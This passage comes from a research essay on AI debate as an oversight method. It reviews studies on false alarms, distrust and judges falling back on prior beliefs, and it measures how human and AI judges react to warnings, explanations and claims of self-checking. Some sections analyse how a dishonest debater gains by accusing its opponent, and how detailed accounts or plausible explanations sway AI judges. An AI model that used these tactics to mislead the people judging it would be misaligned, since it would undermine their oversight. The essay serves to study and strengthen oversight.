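The result might not hold for alarms that are false much more often. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts that a West African system produced over 11 months and classified 313 as false.

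### Acting on an alarm and relaxing without one

People can respond to an alarm in two ways. Compliance means acting when it sounds, and reliance means relaxing when it is silent. False alarms give people a reason to comply less, and missed dangers give them a reason to rely less. *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) tested whether compliance and reliance are separate, and found that false alarms reduced both, while misses seemed to reduce only reliance.

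Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, reports that false alarms have also harmed performance and trust more than misses in many studies. Müller cautions that most of these studies used tasks in which the danger was hard to see. When people could easily spot the system's errors, misses and false alarms reduced their trust about equally. A debate judge, who knows less than the debaters, will usually find errors hard to spot.

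Ignoring alarms can help people do their other tasks. In Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), student pilots did a tracking task that resembled flying while an alert helped them watch for other aircraft. As the alert became more prone to false alarms, the pilots complied with it less and performed better on the tracking task. A judge who stopped reacting to accusations might have more attention left for the arguments.

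A judge complies with a debater's warning by rechecking the claim or giving it less weight, and relies on the debater by accepting claims it doesn't warn about. Suppose a debater warns about 95% of its opponent's false claims and 60% of the true ones. A false claim is then only 1.6 times as likely as a true one to draw a warning (0.95/0.60), so a warning is weak evidence that a claim is false. But a true claim is 8 times as likely as a false one to draw no warning (0.40/0.05), so the absence of a warning is much stronger evidence that a claim is true. The judge should therefore give this debater's warnings little weight but still rely on it when it doesn't warn. If false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance, as in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, a judge who starts ignoring the warnings may also stop relying on their absence.

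### Responding to only some of the alarms

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that most people respond to alarms about as often as they expect the alarms to be true, a habit called probability matching. If a quarter of alarms are true, a person who matches will respond to about a quarter of them. Bliss had earlier studied cry-wolf effects in his doctoral dissertation, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect on Alarm Responses* (1993).

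Responding to a random share of warnings is rarely the best policy. Somebody who can't tell true tornado warnings from false ones, and who takes shelter for a random quarter of them, will shelter in only a quarter of real tornadoes. It is better to work out whether the precaution is worthwhile and then do the same thing every time. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes such choices as cost-loss decisions, in which people either take a precaution at a guaranteed cost or risk a larger loss. The precaution is worthwhile if the probability of danger is greater than the cost divided by the loss. If salting a road costs $1,000 and prevents $6,000 of damage, the threshold is one in six, so a warning that is right a quarter of the time is worth acting on every time.

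Probability matching would also make a debate judge somewhat less accurate. In the model where the honest debater warns 90% of the time and the dishonest one 80% of the time, a lone warning comes from the honest debater in 69% of cases. A judge who always sided with the lone warner would be right in 69% of those debates. A judge who matched, siding with the warner in a random 69% of them, would be right in only 57% (0.69² + 0.31²).

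When both debaters warn of manipulation, a judge who matches their trust in warnings to how often warnings are true might believe each accusation about half the time, which amounts to tossing a coin. Matching makes more sense for choosing which disputed claims to check, since a judge short of time may not be able to check them all. But if a check takes a minute and a wrong verdict would do serious harm, then under the cost-loss rule it is worth checking nearly every warning that points to something checkable, even when most such warnings are false.

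*Combating Cry Wolf* (Fallon, 2004) found that people responded more appropriately to spoken alarms they perceived as urgent, and that urgency lessened the cry-wolf effect. An engineer can reserve the urgent voice for serious dangers, but debaters have no reason to do this, so both would soon sound urgent all the time.

LeClerc also notes that people who learn about a rare event through repeated experience tend to treat it as less likely than people who read its probability. If real manipulation were rare, a judge who had sat through a hundred harmless debates might underestimate its likelihood, even after reading an accurate figure for how often it happens.

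### Resisting a confident accuser

Unlike a tornado warning, a debater's warning is an accusation of dishonesty, and people may hesitate to accept it even if they have never heard a false alarm from the same source. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) tested this with an AI lie detector in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*. They showed 373 people written accounts of car accidents, operations and missed deadlines, half of them true and half containing lies.

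Each account came with a rating from a fictitious detector, on a scale from −50 (a confident "lie") to +50 (a confident "true"). The detector was 54% accurate for some participants and 89% accurate for others, and the researchers told them which. Participants then rated each account on the same scale. The table shows the average distance between their ratings and the detector's.

| Detector's verdict | 54% accurate detector | 89% accurate detector |
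|---|---|---|
| "Lie" | 22 points towards "true" | 17 points towards "true" |
| "True" | 8 points towards "lie" | 3 points towards "lie" |

Participants departed much further from the detector's verdict when it labeled an account a lie than when it labeled one true. They also departed further when the detector was more confident, particularly for accounts it labeled lies. This made them worse at the task. The accurate detector alone had an AUC of 0.90, but people using it scored 0.76. With the poor detector, people scored 0.57 and the detector alone scored 0.54, which is not a reliable difference.

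Loconte and colleagues explain the pattern partly with Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, which holds that people assume others are honest because most people seldom lie, and become suspicious only when something prompts them to. A confident accusation given without a reason may not be enough to prompt suspicion. People also know that falsely calling someone a liar has social consequences, so they may prefer a moderate rating. Participants who thought they could outperform the detector departed further from its judgments, which suggests some overconfidence.

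The study measured the distance between the detector's rating and the participant's, so its results don't show that a confident accusation convinces people less than a hesitant one. If the detector gives −5 and a participant gives +5, the distance is 10 points. If the detector gives −45 and the participant gives −15, the distance is 30 points, but the participant is more convinced that the account is a lie. People who stay near the middle of the scale will be further from a confident detector than from a hesitant one.

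Participants followed the detector's verdicts of "true" more closely than its accusations. The detector's ratings averaged about 25 points from the midpoint in either direction. Subtracting the average gap between participants' ratings and the detector's puts participants about 20 points on the "true" side after a verdict of "true", but only about 5 points on the "lie" side after a verdict of "lie". No group rated the accounts without a detector, though, so we can't tell how much the accusations moved people.

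If judges treat a debater's bare accusation in the same way, they will tend to give the accused the benefit of the doubt. This would protect honest debaters from false accusations, but it would also protect manipulative debaters from true ones. The reluctance may be weaker in AI debate for two reasons. First, Loconte and colleagues list hidden goals, inconsistencies and warnings from third parties among the things that disrupt the assumption of honesty, and a debate judge already knows that each debater wants to win and that they contradict each other. Second, the people in the experiment were judging other people's accounts of their own lives, and they would probably feel less uncomfortable calling an AI system a liar.

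### Whether a cry-wolf effect can form without feedback

Somebody who ignores a tornado warning can usually tell by evening whether there was a tornado, and air traffic controllers can see whether two aircraft come too close. This feedback lets people discover false alarms, although the 39% estimate in the survey by Lim and colleagues suggests they don't always count them accurately. A debate judge usually doesn't learn which answer was right, because there would be little need for the debate if somebody could reliably tell the judge.

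Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much this matters. University students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that argued for an answer the researchers chose. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, right half the time, or always wrong, depending on the group. In the fifth, it argued against the student's own answer. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation and others didn't. The table gives the share of students who switched to the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

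| | Assistant always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, with feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |

In the first two experiments, the last question was one on which the student was unsure, so many would have switched by chance. In the third, it was one that the student had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. The researchers also assigned students to feedback or no feedback at random in that experiment, which makes the comparison more reliable. Without feedback, a record of four wrong answers out of four did nothing to reduce the assistant's influence. (The difference between 48% and 38% could be due to chance.)

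Students began with a lot of trust and lost it only when they saw evidence of mistakes. With feedback, the share of disagreeing students persuaded by the assistant that was always wrong fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. Without feedback, the share did not clearly change.

Some students in the third experiment saw a one-line message giving an answer instead of a conversation. That message resembles a bare warning, since neither gives the reader anything to check. With feedback, it persuaded 25% of students when earlier messages had been right and 6% when they had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%, not a reliable difference.

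These students received advice, not accusations, and heard from no opponent who might have exposed some of the assistant's mistakes. The experiments were also short, and a judge who had read hundreds of debates might notice more. But the results suggest that a judge who never learns the correct answers could go on believing warnings long after they had stopped being accurate. In a debate, that might be a bigger danger than fatigue. A debater who made a false accusation would lose no credibility in later debates, and the judge would keep siding with a debater who was the only one to give a warning, even after an ideal judge would have begun to discount such warnings.

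Judges have some information of their own. In the first conversation, before the assistant had a track record, students who disagreed with it switched to its answer 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. They were confident about these questions and could apparently detect some bad arguments. Jones and colleagues also cite older experiments in which people learned without feedback which human advisers to trust, for instance by noticing that an adviser's guess at a historical date was wildly off. A judge could notice a false accusation in the same way if the debate refuted it, as A's atlas refutes B's charge of trickery.

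But people who notice errors don't always respond to them. In the second experiment, students who got no feedback rated the assistant that was always right as making fewer mistakes than the other two, but it persuaded them no more often.

In the model with two warning rates, a judge can also work out both rates by counting warnings, without learning the correct answer to any debate. Suppose both debaters warn in 27% of debates, only one does in 66%, and neither does in 7%. The average number of warnings per debate is 2 × 0.27 + 0.66, or 1.2, so the two rates add up to 1.2. Since the debaters decide independently, the rates multiply to 0.27. Only 90% and 30% fit both conditions. The judge still doesn't know which rate belongs to the honest debater, so a lone warning could count for or against the debater who gave it.

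If the judge instead saw both debaters warn in 81% of debates and only one warn in 18%, both rates would have to be 90%, and the judge could conclude that the warnings were worthless. So a cry-wolf effect can in principle form without feedback when warnings are nearly always mutual. Real judges might reason more simply. A judge who assumes that one debater is honest can infer that when each accuses the other of manipulation, at least one accusation is false. Nobody seems to have tested whether people make this inference. The students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues had only one assistant each, so no second assistant contradicted it.

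Telling judges the right answers would not show them whether the accusations of manipulation were true. In the first experiment, students who had learned that the assistant was always wrong thought it was about as likely to be making honest mistakes as to be following instructions to mislead them (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). It had in fact been told to mislead them. A debater can also lie while defending the right answer, as in "Stalemate in Space". After many debates with feedback, judges would know how often an accuser's answer was right, but not how often the accused debater had manipulated them.

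## Does a judge who trusts neither side fall back on prior belief?

A judge who never learns the right answers may keep trusting warnings for a long time. But if the accusations persuade the judge that both debaters are manipulative, the judge must still choose an answer. When the options are Rome and New York, rejecting one means choosing the other, so if the judge gives no weight to either side's arguments, only prior belief can favour one answer over the other.

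Political research and a recent debate experiment have found people keeping or returning to earlier beliefs after hearing both sides. Neither shows that accusations cause this.

### How much distrust it takes

Few judges distrust a debate completely. A simple way to represent partial distrust is to shrink the effect of the arguments:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + λ × log likelihood ratio

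The posterior odds are the judge's odds after the debate, and the likelihood ratio covers both sides' arguments together. The weight λ (lambda) is 1 for a judge who takes the arguments at full value, like the ideal judge in the model with two warning rates, and 0 for a judge who ignores them. At a λ of 0.5, the arguments move the judge's log odds half as far as they should.

The table gives the judge's final probability for the right answer under three different priors, assuming the arguments have a likelihood ratio of 6 in favour of that answer.

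| Weight on the arguments (λ) | Prior of 20% | Prior of 40% | Prior of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 62% | 79% |
| 0.2 | 26% | 49% | 68% |
| 0 | 20% | 40% | 60% |

The judge who starts at 40% on the right answer picks the wrong one once λ falls below about 0.23. A judge who starts at 20% does so below 0.77, and a judge who starts at 60% never does, however distrustful. The threshold is the log of the prior odds against the right answer, divided by the log of the likelihood ratio. It is about 0.22 for the judge who gave Rome 30% and A's latitudes a likelihood ratio of 50.

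Distrust therefore changes the verdicts only of judges who initially favoured the wrong answer, the ones debate is supposed to help. If half the judges start with 40% confidence in the right answer and half with 60%, all of them reach it at full trust, but only half do at a λ of 0.2, which is no better than with no debate.

The effect would be hard to see in debates about unfamiliar stories, like the debates Michael and colleagues ran, because most judges start close to 50%. A judge who starts at 45% picks the wrong answer only if λ drops below 0.11.

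A low λ doesn't prove distrust, either. Psychologists have long found that people often revise their probabilities less than the evidence justifies, and a judge who skims the transcript would do the same. To attribute a low λ to the accusations, a researcher would have to compare the same debates with and without them.

### Distrust of one side only

If the judge believes one accusation and dismisses the other, each side's arguments need a separate weight, as in the earlier calculation where the judge suspected A of inventing the latitudes.

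Suppose the judge again starts at 40%. The ratio of 6 now combines strong arguments from A, which multiply the odds of the right answer by 12, with weaker ones from B, which halve those odds.

| Whom the judge distrusts | Weight on A (right) | Weight on B (wrong) | Final probability for A's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.2 | 49% |
| B only | 1 | 0.2 | 87% |
| A only | 0.2 | 1 | 35% |

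If the judge distrusts only A, the judge's belief in A's answer ends up below the prior, because B's arguments still count in full. It also takes less distrust to change the verdict. The judge switches to B's answer when the weight on A falls below about 0.44, compared with 0.23 when the judge distrusts both debaters.

A dishonest debater gains more from an accusation that makes the judge distrust only its opponent than from one that makes the judge distrust both debaters. An honest debater that can't refute an accusation against it is better off if the judge distrusts its opponent too.

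### Judges who may abstain

When a judge has to name a winner, a final probability of 49% produces the same verdict as a probability of 1%. If the judge reports the probability instead, developers can see that a debate ending at 49% settled almost nothing. If they use verdicts as reward labels, they can give that debate's verdict little weight.

Allowing judges to abstain also avoids forced guesses, but when trust is low, the remaining verdicts come mostly from people who had a firm opinion before the debate. Suppose judges abstain unless they are at least 70% sure of an answer, and the arguments again favor the right answer by a ratio of 6. At full trust, judges who initially gave the right answer more than a 28% chance choose it, and only those who gave it less than 7% choose the wrong one. At a λ of 0.2, judges who started above 62% choose the right answer, those who started below 23%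 choose the wrong one, and everybody in between abstains.

### Attack campaigns

Elections are one place to look for this pattern, because candidates routinely attack each other and voters can choose not to vote. In *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns*, Lau, Sigelman and Rovner (2007) combined the research and found no reliable evidence that negative campaigning wins votes or lowers overall turnout. They did find that negative campaigning slightly lowers trust in government and people's sense that they have any political influence.

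Opposite changes in different groups could cancel out in overall turnout. *Is Negative Campaigning Demobilizing the Middle?* (2012), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, quotes the meta-analysis on this point. Negative campaigns seemed to raise turnout among partisans and lower it among independents, as the abstention example would suggest. But only nine studies had examined this, and the result was not statistically significant.

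The meta-analysis measures a loss of trust more than a return to priors. The trust it measures is in government, not in the two candidates, and the average effect on votes doesn't show whether people who heard attacks from both sides went back to their usual party.

*What the research shows*, Polarization Research Lab's review of work on negative campaigning, reports that attacks reduce goodwill towards the attacker more than towards the target. If judges reacted in the same way, they would give less weight to an accuser's own arguments. The review also reports that fact-checks work well against attack advertisements that contain misinformation, which suggests that evidence could help a debater answer a false charge.

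### Arguments that cancel out

Experiments on framing come closer to measuring a return to priors. A frame presents an issue so that one consideration stands out. For example, one frame for an extremist group's planned rally might emphasise free speech and another public safety. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, Sniderman and Theriault (2004) gave some people a single frame and others two opposing frames. A single frame tended to pull opinion in its direction, but people who saw both tended to take the side that matched their existing political values.

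These people did fall back on their prior beliefs, but that doesn't mean they distrusted either side. Two equally good arguments for opposite answers have a combined likelihood ratio of 1, so a judge who trusts both completely will also end up at the prior. Researchers can only tell balanced arguments from total distrust by making one side's argument better.

Chong and Druckman (2007) tested competing frames in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, asking adults and students about a hate group's rally and a plan to manage urban growth. When a strong frame competed with a weak one, opinion generally moved towards the strong one. People who hear both sides can therefore respond to the quality of the arguments, which a judge who gave neither side any weight (λ = 0) would not do. The quality of a frame also mattered more than how often people saw it, so a debater may gain little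 by repeating the same accusation.

Neither experiment involved accusations of manipulation, and neither issue had a correct answer. The results suggest how judges might treat evenly matched arguments, but not whether judges would still weigh arguments after each side had accused the other of manipulation.

### Disputes that nobody settles

Mutual accusations can leave the judge with a factual dispute they can't resolve. Ohio State University's *Passive News Reports May Lead Readers To Feel They Can't Find* (2011) describes an experiment by Raymond Pingree, a communication researcher. He gave each of 538 students one of four versions of a news story about an invented health care bill. In the story, opponents claimed that the bill would cost far more than the estimated $200 million and that it duplicated Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. Two versions only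 reported the disputes, while the other two gave facts showing which side was right.

Among students who were interested in the issue, those who read an unresolved version felt less able to find the truth in politics. Pingree speculated that this might lead people to ignore politics or tolerate dishonest politicians. The students' lower confidence in their own judgement isn't evidence that they returned to a prior belief. The bill was invented, so they could hardly have had a firm opinion about its cost beforehand.

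In a later experiment, Pingree, Brossard and McLeod (2014), *Effects of journalistic adjudication on factual beliefs, news evaluations, information seeking*, found that stories that settled a dispute could correct readers' factual beliefs and improved their opinion of the news. But the stories also made readers who were less interested in the issue less confident that they could find the truth. Someone paid to judge hundreds of debates might be similarly uninterested. Such a judge could lose confidence and still choose the right answer, so measuring confidence is no substitute for measuring verdicts.

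### A debate experiment that recorded prior beliefs

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* provides more direct evidence, because the researchers asked judges what they believed both before and after a debate. The debates covered ten topics in science and technology, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and lab-grown embryo models. Each topic had ten questions, and each question had one true and one false statement.

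For one question about supersonic aircraft, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false statement was that the country had funded exploratory research and then decided such flights were not viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the statements over three rounds, in turns of up to 100 words.

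Participants first chose between a true and a false general belief, for example about whether anybody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then picked one of the two narrower statements, read the debate and picked again. The researchers recruited about 690 people online and kept 507, divided among five versions of the experiment. The main version, in which one person read a debate and judged the question it was about, had only 92 participants.

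Of these 92 people, 38 (41.3%) chose the true statement before the debate and 53 (57.6%) afterwards. Among 80 people who questioned a single AI consultant instead, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be due to chance.

The number of people who changed their minds is more relevant to priors. After the debate, 69 of the 92 judges kept their original answer, and 34 of those were right, about what chance would produce. The other 23 switched, 19 of them to the true statement, so the debates were informative for the people they moved. The study can't show whether the judges who didn't switch distrusted the debaters, found the arguments evenly matched or had good reasons for their first choice. People who spoke to a consultant switched more often (34 out of 80), but about as often to the wrong answer as to the right one.

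Accuracy rose from 20% to 44% among judges who began with the false general belief, so they did not simply stick to that belief. Accuracy rose from 62% to 70% among judges who began with the true one. The first group had more room to improve, and neither rise is statistically significant on its own.

### What the statistics can support

The overall rise is statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). But the final accuracy of 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so these judges might have done no better than chance.

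The totals also depend on how the researchers built the sample. When one general belief was more common, they randomly discarded some of the people who held it, so that roughly half the judges began with each belief. A sample with more people who held the true belief would have started with higher accuracy and probably gained less. The researchers also wrote the true and false statements themselves, without having experts check them.

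Each participant judged only one debate, so nobody had time to grow tired of warnings. The study varied the type of judge and how judges reached a decision, but it did not vary accusations, and the debaters followed the same rules throughout. The paper prints one round of the supersonic debate, in which the debaters dispute each other's facts but not each other's honesty. The experiment shows that ordinary debate can move some people away from a wrong prior, but not whether it would still do so if both debaters spent some of their 300 words on warnings.

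The researchers also looked at confidence, which is relevant to abstention. Of the people who had read a debate, including some who then discussed it with others, 61% were right. Among the 28% who rated their confidence at least 85 out of 100, 75% were right. Accepting only these confident verdicts would have raised accuracy but discarded nearly three-quarters of all verdicts.

Majority votes also helped, since they can cancel individual mistakes. When the researchers sorted the existing judgements into 72 groups of three, the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. Groups in which most people had begun with the false general belief were still right only 42% of the time, because voting preserves a mistake that most of the group shares.

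### Priors given to AI judges

The same study also tested eight AI models as judges. Five were commercial models nearly as capable as the debaters, and three were small, much weaker open-source models. Since the models probably knew many of the facts from training, the researchers ran versions in which the judge's instructions assigned it a true or a false general belief. The table shows how often the five commercial models chose the true statement before and after the debate.

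| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned a true belief | Assigned a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90% | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% |
| GPT-4o | 86% → 85% | 90% → 95% | 18% → 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 99% → 100% | 6% → 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% |

When the models had no assigned belief, the three open-source models all did worse after reading debates, though the drop was statistically significant only for Gemma 3 4B, which fell from 72% to 48%. Among the other models, only GPT-5.2's improvement was statistically significant, but they had little room to improve because they started at 85% or more.

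When assigned a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 were less accurate after the debate than before it. GPT-5.2 initially chose the true statement in 33 of 198 cases despite the false belief, but switched away from it in 28 of those 33. Distrust can't explain this, because in the λ model it returns a judge to the prior but never past it.

A possible explanation is that, because each debater had to argue from the general belief on its side, the debate made it clearer which statement matched the belief in the judge's instructions. A judge that keeps its general belief can then apply it more consistently and so become more wrong. But GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro moved towards the truth under the same conditions. The judges also had instructions both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons, so some of the models may have been following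 the first instruction.

When Claude Sonnet 4 held a false belief, it usually reported less confidence in its correct verdicts than in its incorrect ones. Letting it abstain when uncertain would not have helped, because that would have discarded most of these correct verdicts.

Some of the small models seem to have fallen back on argument order instead of prior belief. With no assigned belief, Llama 3.1 8B chose the true statement 83% of the time when the argument for it came first, but 42% when it came second. For Gemma 3 4B the figures were 68% and 27%. Llama had been right 74% of the time before reading anything, so it would have done better to keep its prior in the half of its debates where the argument for the true statement came second.

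## Do AI judges become over-suspicious too?

Most of the evidence on suspicion so far comes from people, but AI models will judge many debates, particularly when developers need thousands of verdicts for training. Experiments from 2026 show that AI judges can also become more suspicious, or more trusting, without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The direction varies between experiments, even for the same model. None of these experiments had two debaters accuse each other, so they don't show how accusations change AI judges.

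### When an assistant describes its own checking

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five AI models to audit restaurant recommendations from an AI assistant. Each of the 19 tasks had a request with several requirements, a list of restaurants and excerpts from Yelp reviews. One request was for a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. In the correct version of this task, the assistant recommended Le Sel, which met all three requirements, and in the flawed version it recommended Chateau West, which was too expensive. Every flawed recommendation broke exactly one requirement, and the excerpts always included a review that showed the problem, in this case a complaint about an $80 meal for two.

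The researchers also varied the assistant's account of how it reached its recommendation. Judges saw either no account, a four-step summary, a longer walkthrough of every requirement, or that walkthrough plus a claim to have re-examined one requirement and confirmed it. In the flawed versions, that claim was false because it concerned the requirement that the restaurant didn't meet. Half of the time, each review carried a label naming the restaurant it described. Every model judged every combination three times, which produced 4,551 usable judgments.

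The judges hardly ever missed a flawed recommendation. They rejected 99.3% of them when there was no account and 100% when there was a walkthrough, and 98% of these rejections named the requirement that the restaurant actually broke. But three of the models also rejected many correct recommendations, and did so more often when the account was more detailed:

| Judge | No labels, no account | No labels, most detailed account | Labels, no account | Labels, most detailed account |
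|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

Three of the five judges are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The other two, the frontier models Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, changed much less. Without labels, Opus 4.6's rate of wrong rejection rose from 22% to 30%, and Opus 4.7's rose from 26% to 37%. Across all five judges, each step up in detail multiplied the odds of rejecting a correct recommendation by 1.44, so three steps roughly tripled them.

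Without labels, average accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, the criterion dropped from −0.94 to −1.58, and sensitivity (d′) rose from 2.42 to 2.68. Chen and colleagues conclude that the judges became more suspicious but no less able. The sensitivity result is less secure than it looks, because d′ depends partly on how many flaws the judges miss, and they missed only about 4 of 570 even with no account. Flaws that were harder to spot would give a better measurement.

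The extra suspicion caused by a walkthrough is worthwhile only if a missed flaw does at least 15 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. In 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, the unlabelled judges would miss 7 flaws and wrongly reject 195 correct recommendations without an account. With a walkthrough, they would miss no flaws but wrongly reject 300 correct recommendations.

Letting uncertain judges abstain wouldn't always help. Qwen3-Next's average reported confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Gemma's was about 16 points lower when it wrongly rejected a recommendation than when it correctly accepted one, so abstention might work for it.

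### Why the judges rejected correct work

Without labels, a judge could read that some restaurant was overpriced without knowing which one. The judges gave this as their reason in about 60% of their wrong rejections. With labels, no judge gave this reason, and wrong rejections became much rarer. But the three open-weight models still rejected more correct recommendations as the accounts grew more detailed. In about half of the remaining wrong rejections, the judge treated a requirement as broken because no review confirmed that the restaurant met it. The judges' stated reasons may not be what caused their verdicts.

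Chen and colleagues argue that the judges reacted to the assistant's claims that it had checked its work, not to the length of the account. They point out that the longest account led to no more wrong rejections than the second longest. But the longest account also contained the most such claims, so this comparison doesn't favour either explanation. A long account without them would be a better test.

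A debater accused of manipulation may defend itself by describing how careful it has been. If A answered B's charge with seven steps on how it had verified the latitudes, a judge like Qwen3-Next might trust the latitudes less. Naming the atlas in one line would probably be safer. Labels suggest that accusations should be specific too, since a judge can look into "the point about snow" more easily than "A is manipulating you".

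These are guesses, because the assistant argued only for its own recommendation and accused nobody. The judges also had to accept or reject one recommendation, not choose between two answers. Every judge's instructions included a warning that the assistant was sometimes wrong, so the experiment can't isolate the warning's effect.

### Explanations that make judges more trusting

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a shift in the opposite direction. They asked 14 AI models to judge answers to questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. The judges saw the picture and the proposed answer, sometimes with an explanation supporting it.

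Without explanations, the judges rejected 42% of wrong answers and 23% of right ones. With a plain explanation, they rejected 30% of wrong answers and 13% of right ones. They became less willing to reject answers, with the average criterion (c) rising by about 0.4, but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (sensitivity) didn't clearly change. (The paper defines c with the opposite sign, so it reports a fall.) Overall accuracy dropped by less than two percentage points, so reporting accuracy alone would have hidden the loss in spotting wrong answers.

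Explanations written with deliberate persuasion techniques worked no better than plain ones. Among the 41 techniques tested, those that other AI models rated as more rhetorical were no more effective. A debater could therefore correctly accuse its opponent of using persuasive language but be wrong that the language swayed the judge. All 14 judges became more suspicious when they saw explanations that belonged to a different question, and the share of right answers they rejected rose by 31 percentage points.

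Gemma 3 27B took part in both experiments. More detailed accounts made it reject more of the correct restaurant recommendations, but plain explanations made it reject fewer right answers about pictures (18%, down from 33%). The direction of the shift therefore depends on more than the model. One possible reason is that the restaurant judges could check the reviews themselves, while the picture judges often couldn't read the pictures well and were right only 52% of the time on average when they answered the questions directly. But difficulty reading the pictures can't be the whole reason, because persuasive explanations still lowered their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77% on an easier set of questions, where they were right 93% of the time.

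In a debate, both answers come with a plausible explanation, so a judge that believed explanations too readily might favour neither side overall. But it would depend heavily on each debater to expose the other's mistakes.

### Warning an AI judge about a source

Few researchers seem to have told an AI judge that a particular speaker is manipulative. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, did something similar with a written record. Their judges checked answers that cited internet standards, technical documents that newer ones sometimes replace. The judges saw the title, date and abstract of an older and a newer document, and a line from a record stating whether the cited document was still in force.

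The researchers had deleted half of the replacements from this record, so it wrongly listed 24 outdated documents as current. Some judges also saw a warning that the record was incomplete. To measure false alarms, the researchers included 48 sound answers that cited an older document that a newer one had updated but not replaced. The record correctly listed all of these older documents as in force.

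| Judge | Outdated citations caught, no warning | Outdated citations caught, warning | Sound citations wrongly flagged, no warning | Sound citations wrongly flagged, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 24 | 22 of 24 | 0 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 of 24 | 23 of 24 | 0 of 48 | 8 of 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 24 | 17 of 24 | 4 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0 of 24 | 5 of 24 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

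The warning helped a great deal, but it also made the judges trust the record less where the record was right, an effect called spillover. Only the improvements for Gemini and GPT-5.5 are statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. With the warning, those two judges and Claude did about as well as they did with no record, and raised about as many false alarms. Shah and colleagues therefore think the judges went back to relying on the documents alone instead of making better use of the record.

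Whether the warning helps on balance depends on how often the record is wrong. If every answer were one of the two kinds in the table, the warning would improve GPT-5.5's verdicts when more than about 22% of the answers cited a document whose replacement was missing. The threshold would be lower for ordinary answers, because the sound citations in the table were deliberately confusing. When an answer cited the newest document, the judges almost never called that document outdated, with or without the warning.

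The warning made the judges more suspicious about missing replacements, but not more critical in general. With or without it, they often complained about something else in answers that cited the newest document, such as an error in the content. Without the warning, 12 to 22 of these 48 correct answers drew such a complaint, compared with 9 to 20 with it. Shah and colleagues suspect that the wording of their questions provoked these complaints.

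This is encouraging for specific warnings in a debate, but conditions were unusually favourable. The warning was true and didn't come from a rival who wanted to win. The judges also had both documents to fall back on, whereas a judge who sets aside a debater's case may have only its prior beliefs to go on.

### Teaching an AI judge to be sceptical

Guo and colleagues also gave AI models their lesson on persuasion strategies. The models, playing simulated American adults, rated single claims on a seven-point scale. With the lesson and the reminder that persuasive claims can be true, GPT-4o mini's average rating rose from 4.03 to 4.69 for true claims and fell from 3.25 to 2.63 for false ones. The model got better at telling true claims from false ones without becoming more suspicious of claims in general.

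The lesson without the reminder made Gemini 2.5 Flash worse at telling true claims from false ones. Its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its rating of false claims didn't fall, so the gap between them shrank from 0.88 to 0.44. With the reminder, the gap was 1.96. The lesson without the reminder hadn't changed people's belief in true claims, so results from people may not predict how a particular AI judge will react.

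Both models are now old, and the claims may have made the task too easy. GPT-4o wrote all the false claims, while the true ones came from news outlets and official sources. A model could score well by noticing which claims sounded like a chatbot wrote them. That cue wouldn't help in an AI debate, where a model writes both sides.

Cai and colleagues tried a simpler method with ten of their picture judges, instructing them to decide conservatively. The judges rejected 25% more wrong answers than when they saw persuasive explanations without the instruction. They also accepted 11% more right answers than when they saw no explanation, but the explanations alone would have raised that figure, so it doesn't show whether the instruction made them reject more right answers. The change in the rejection rate for wrong answers ranged from a rise of 22.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 12B to a fall of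 one point for InternVL3.5 8B.

### Critics that invent faults

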